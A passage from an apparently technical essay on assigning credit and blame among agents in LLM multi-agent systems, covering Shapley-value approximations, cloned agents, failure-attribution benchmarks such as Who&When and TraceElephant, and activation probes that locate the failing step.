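3. A program works out which groups of agents are enough to produce each piece, and drops any group that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. It computes Shapley values from the groups that remain.

In one of the paper's examples, either agents A and B together or agent C alone can supply a diagnosis worth 10 points. A prescription worth 20 points needs A, B and D.

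| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

C completes the diagnosis in every joining order except those where A and B both come before it. That is two thirds of the orders, so C gets two thirds of the credit.

The method suits partly ordered records because it stores which information led to which, not just what came earlier. Swapping two independent messages does not change these links, so the scores should stay the same. However, this holds only if the language model finds the same links in both versions, which it may not do because it reads the messages in order. Jiang and colleagues report that different language models built different graphs but produced similar scores.

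They compared the results with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked independently and software that combined their outputs afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.81, against 0.58 for leave-one-out scores and 0.48 for a language model that divided the credit directly. The method needed about 14 model calls per case, while the exact values needed about 96. With four agents, the correlation was 0.67. The experiment confirms that the method approximates Shapley values when the order of the agents doesn't matter, but it provides little evidence about longer exchanges.

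When agents in a workflow depend on each other, there is no agreed division of credit against which to check the calculated one. For four such workflows, the researchers inserted errors into each agent's output and measured how far the final score dropped. The rank correlation between these drops and the agents' credit averaged 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. Some agents did little of the work but could bring down the whole system when they failed, so credit for a success is an imperfect guide to which agent needs the most protection.

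### Cloned agents

People often run several copies of an agent on the same task, which creates the same problem as copied documents. Jiang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which three identical agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent's leave-one-out score is 0, while its Shapley value is 14/3.

They then assumed that every role in the medical test had an identical clone, and added up the scores by role. The rank correlation of leave-one-out scores with the exact values fell from 0.58 to 0, which follows from arithmetic alone. The paper's figures for the new method and the language model judge are exactly the same with and without clones, which suggests that nobody reran either one. The test therefore doesn't show how well the alternatives handle clones.

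Copies of a model are interchangeable only if they act in parallel and on equal terms. In the sequential debates, the two weak agents run the same model, but the second reads the first's message before it answers. Because they have different information, equal treatment doesn't require them to have equal scores. Merging all copies of a model into one player, as Cluster Shapley does with similar documents, would hide this difference.

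### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, developers want to know which step to repair. Failure attribution looks for a decisive error, a step by a particular agent whose correction would have saved the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state the usual target as

i* = min { i : correcting step i turns the failure into a success }.

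The agents continue from the corrected step, so everything after it may change. The minimum is the earliest step that qualifies, and the agent that acted at that step gets the blame.

The main benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs with labels that experts agreed on. Of these, 58 come from a hand-designed system and 126 from systems that an algorithm assembled. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that the records in Who&When omit too much, because they contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs and software to rerun them.

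| Benchmark | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-built | Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| | EMFA, by Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra, direct question | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built | Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| | EMFA, by Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8, direct question | 78.6% | 39.3% |
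| TraceElephant | Agent that searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| | The same with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

EMFA traces errors along the flow of information and looks separately for loops where agents repeat themselves without progress. The two direct questions come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026). The table shows the model with the best step accuracy on each part of Who&When. The study's percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so a single run in the hand-built part changes accuracy by 3.6 points, and the lead over EMFA may be noise.

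The TraceElephant methods were given the correct answer to the task. Without it, their step accuracies were 26.1% and 27.6%. When Chen and colleagues withheld the inputs and system descriptions from the records, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models' internal activations contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. They took the activations of seven small open models at the last token of each step and trained a linear classifier to recognise the failing one. For Qwen2.5-7B on the algorithm-built runs, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in 14.3% under the best of three prompts. They then found attention heads that tend to attend to the failing step and fed the step those heads picked out into the heads that write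 the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

The classifier has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from labelled runs and the prompted model does not. It may partly learn patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where in a run experts tend to mark the decisive error. A classifier given only the step number would show how much of the result position alone explains. The second experiment is stronger evidence that the models contain usable information, although it also used labelled runs to select the heads.

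### Why "earliest" is a convention

Suppose a research agent reports a wrong figure at step 3, a verifier approves it at step 5, and the final answer repeats it. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed, so both count as decisive errors. Treating each correction as a player gives each step a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas choosing the earliest decisive error puts the blame on the research agent. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that several steps may qualify and that choosing the earliest follows the benchmark's labelling protocol.

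TraceElephant uses a different convention. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the benchmark treats the run as recoverable until that agent fails to do so, and blames the missed check. For the same record, the correct answer is therefore the research agent under one benchmark's rule and the verifier under the other's. The counterfactual test doesn't determine which rule to use, and developers may have good reasons for either, since one identifies the source of the error and the other identifies the safeguard that failed.

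Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example from a real record in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. The task required a place within a five-minute walk. It is unclear whether the coordinating agent caused the failure at step 14 by not passing on the requirement properly, or the browsing agent caused it at step 16 by overlooking the requirement. They too define the root cause as the earliest decisive error, so step 14 is the root cause if correcting either step would have prevented the failure.

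Time gives a meaningful order to steps that depend on each other, but for parallel steps, "earliest" can be as arbitrary as using array order to choose between two nitro groups. Suppose two search agents run at the same time and return the same outdated price, and the writer would have investigated if the prices had differed. Correcting either search would have prevented the failure, so blaming the earliest one means blaming the agent whose result the software happened to store first.

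The definition can also fail to assign blame when a run contains two independent errors, each enough to make the answer wrong, because correcting only one does not fix the answer. As with copies of a fact, finding such errors requires changing several parts at once.

Listing every decisive error would remove the arbitrary choice, much as reporting whole orbits does for molecules. This argument comes from work on graphs, and the benchmarks don't yet test it because they count only one agent and one step as correct. A method that names an equally decisive later step therefore counts as wrong. This rule may explain some of the low step accuracy. The experts who labelled TraceElephant independently also agreed less about steps than about agents, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).
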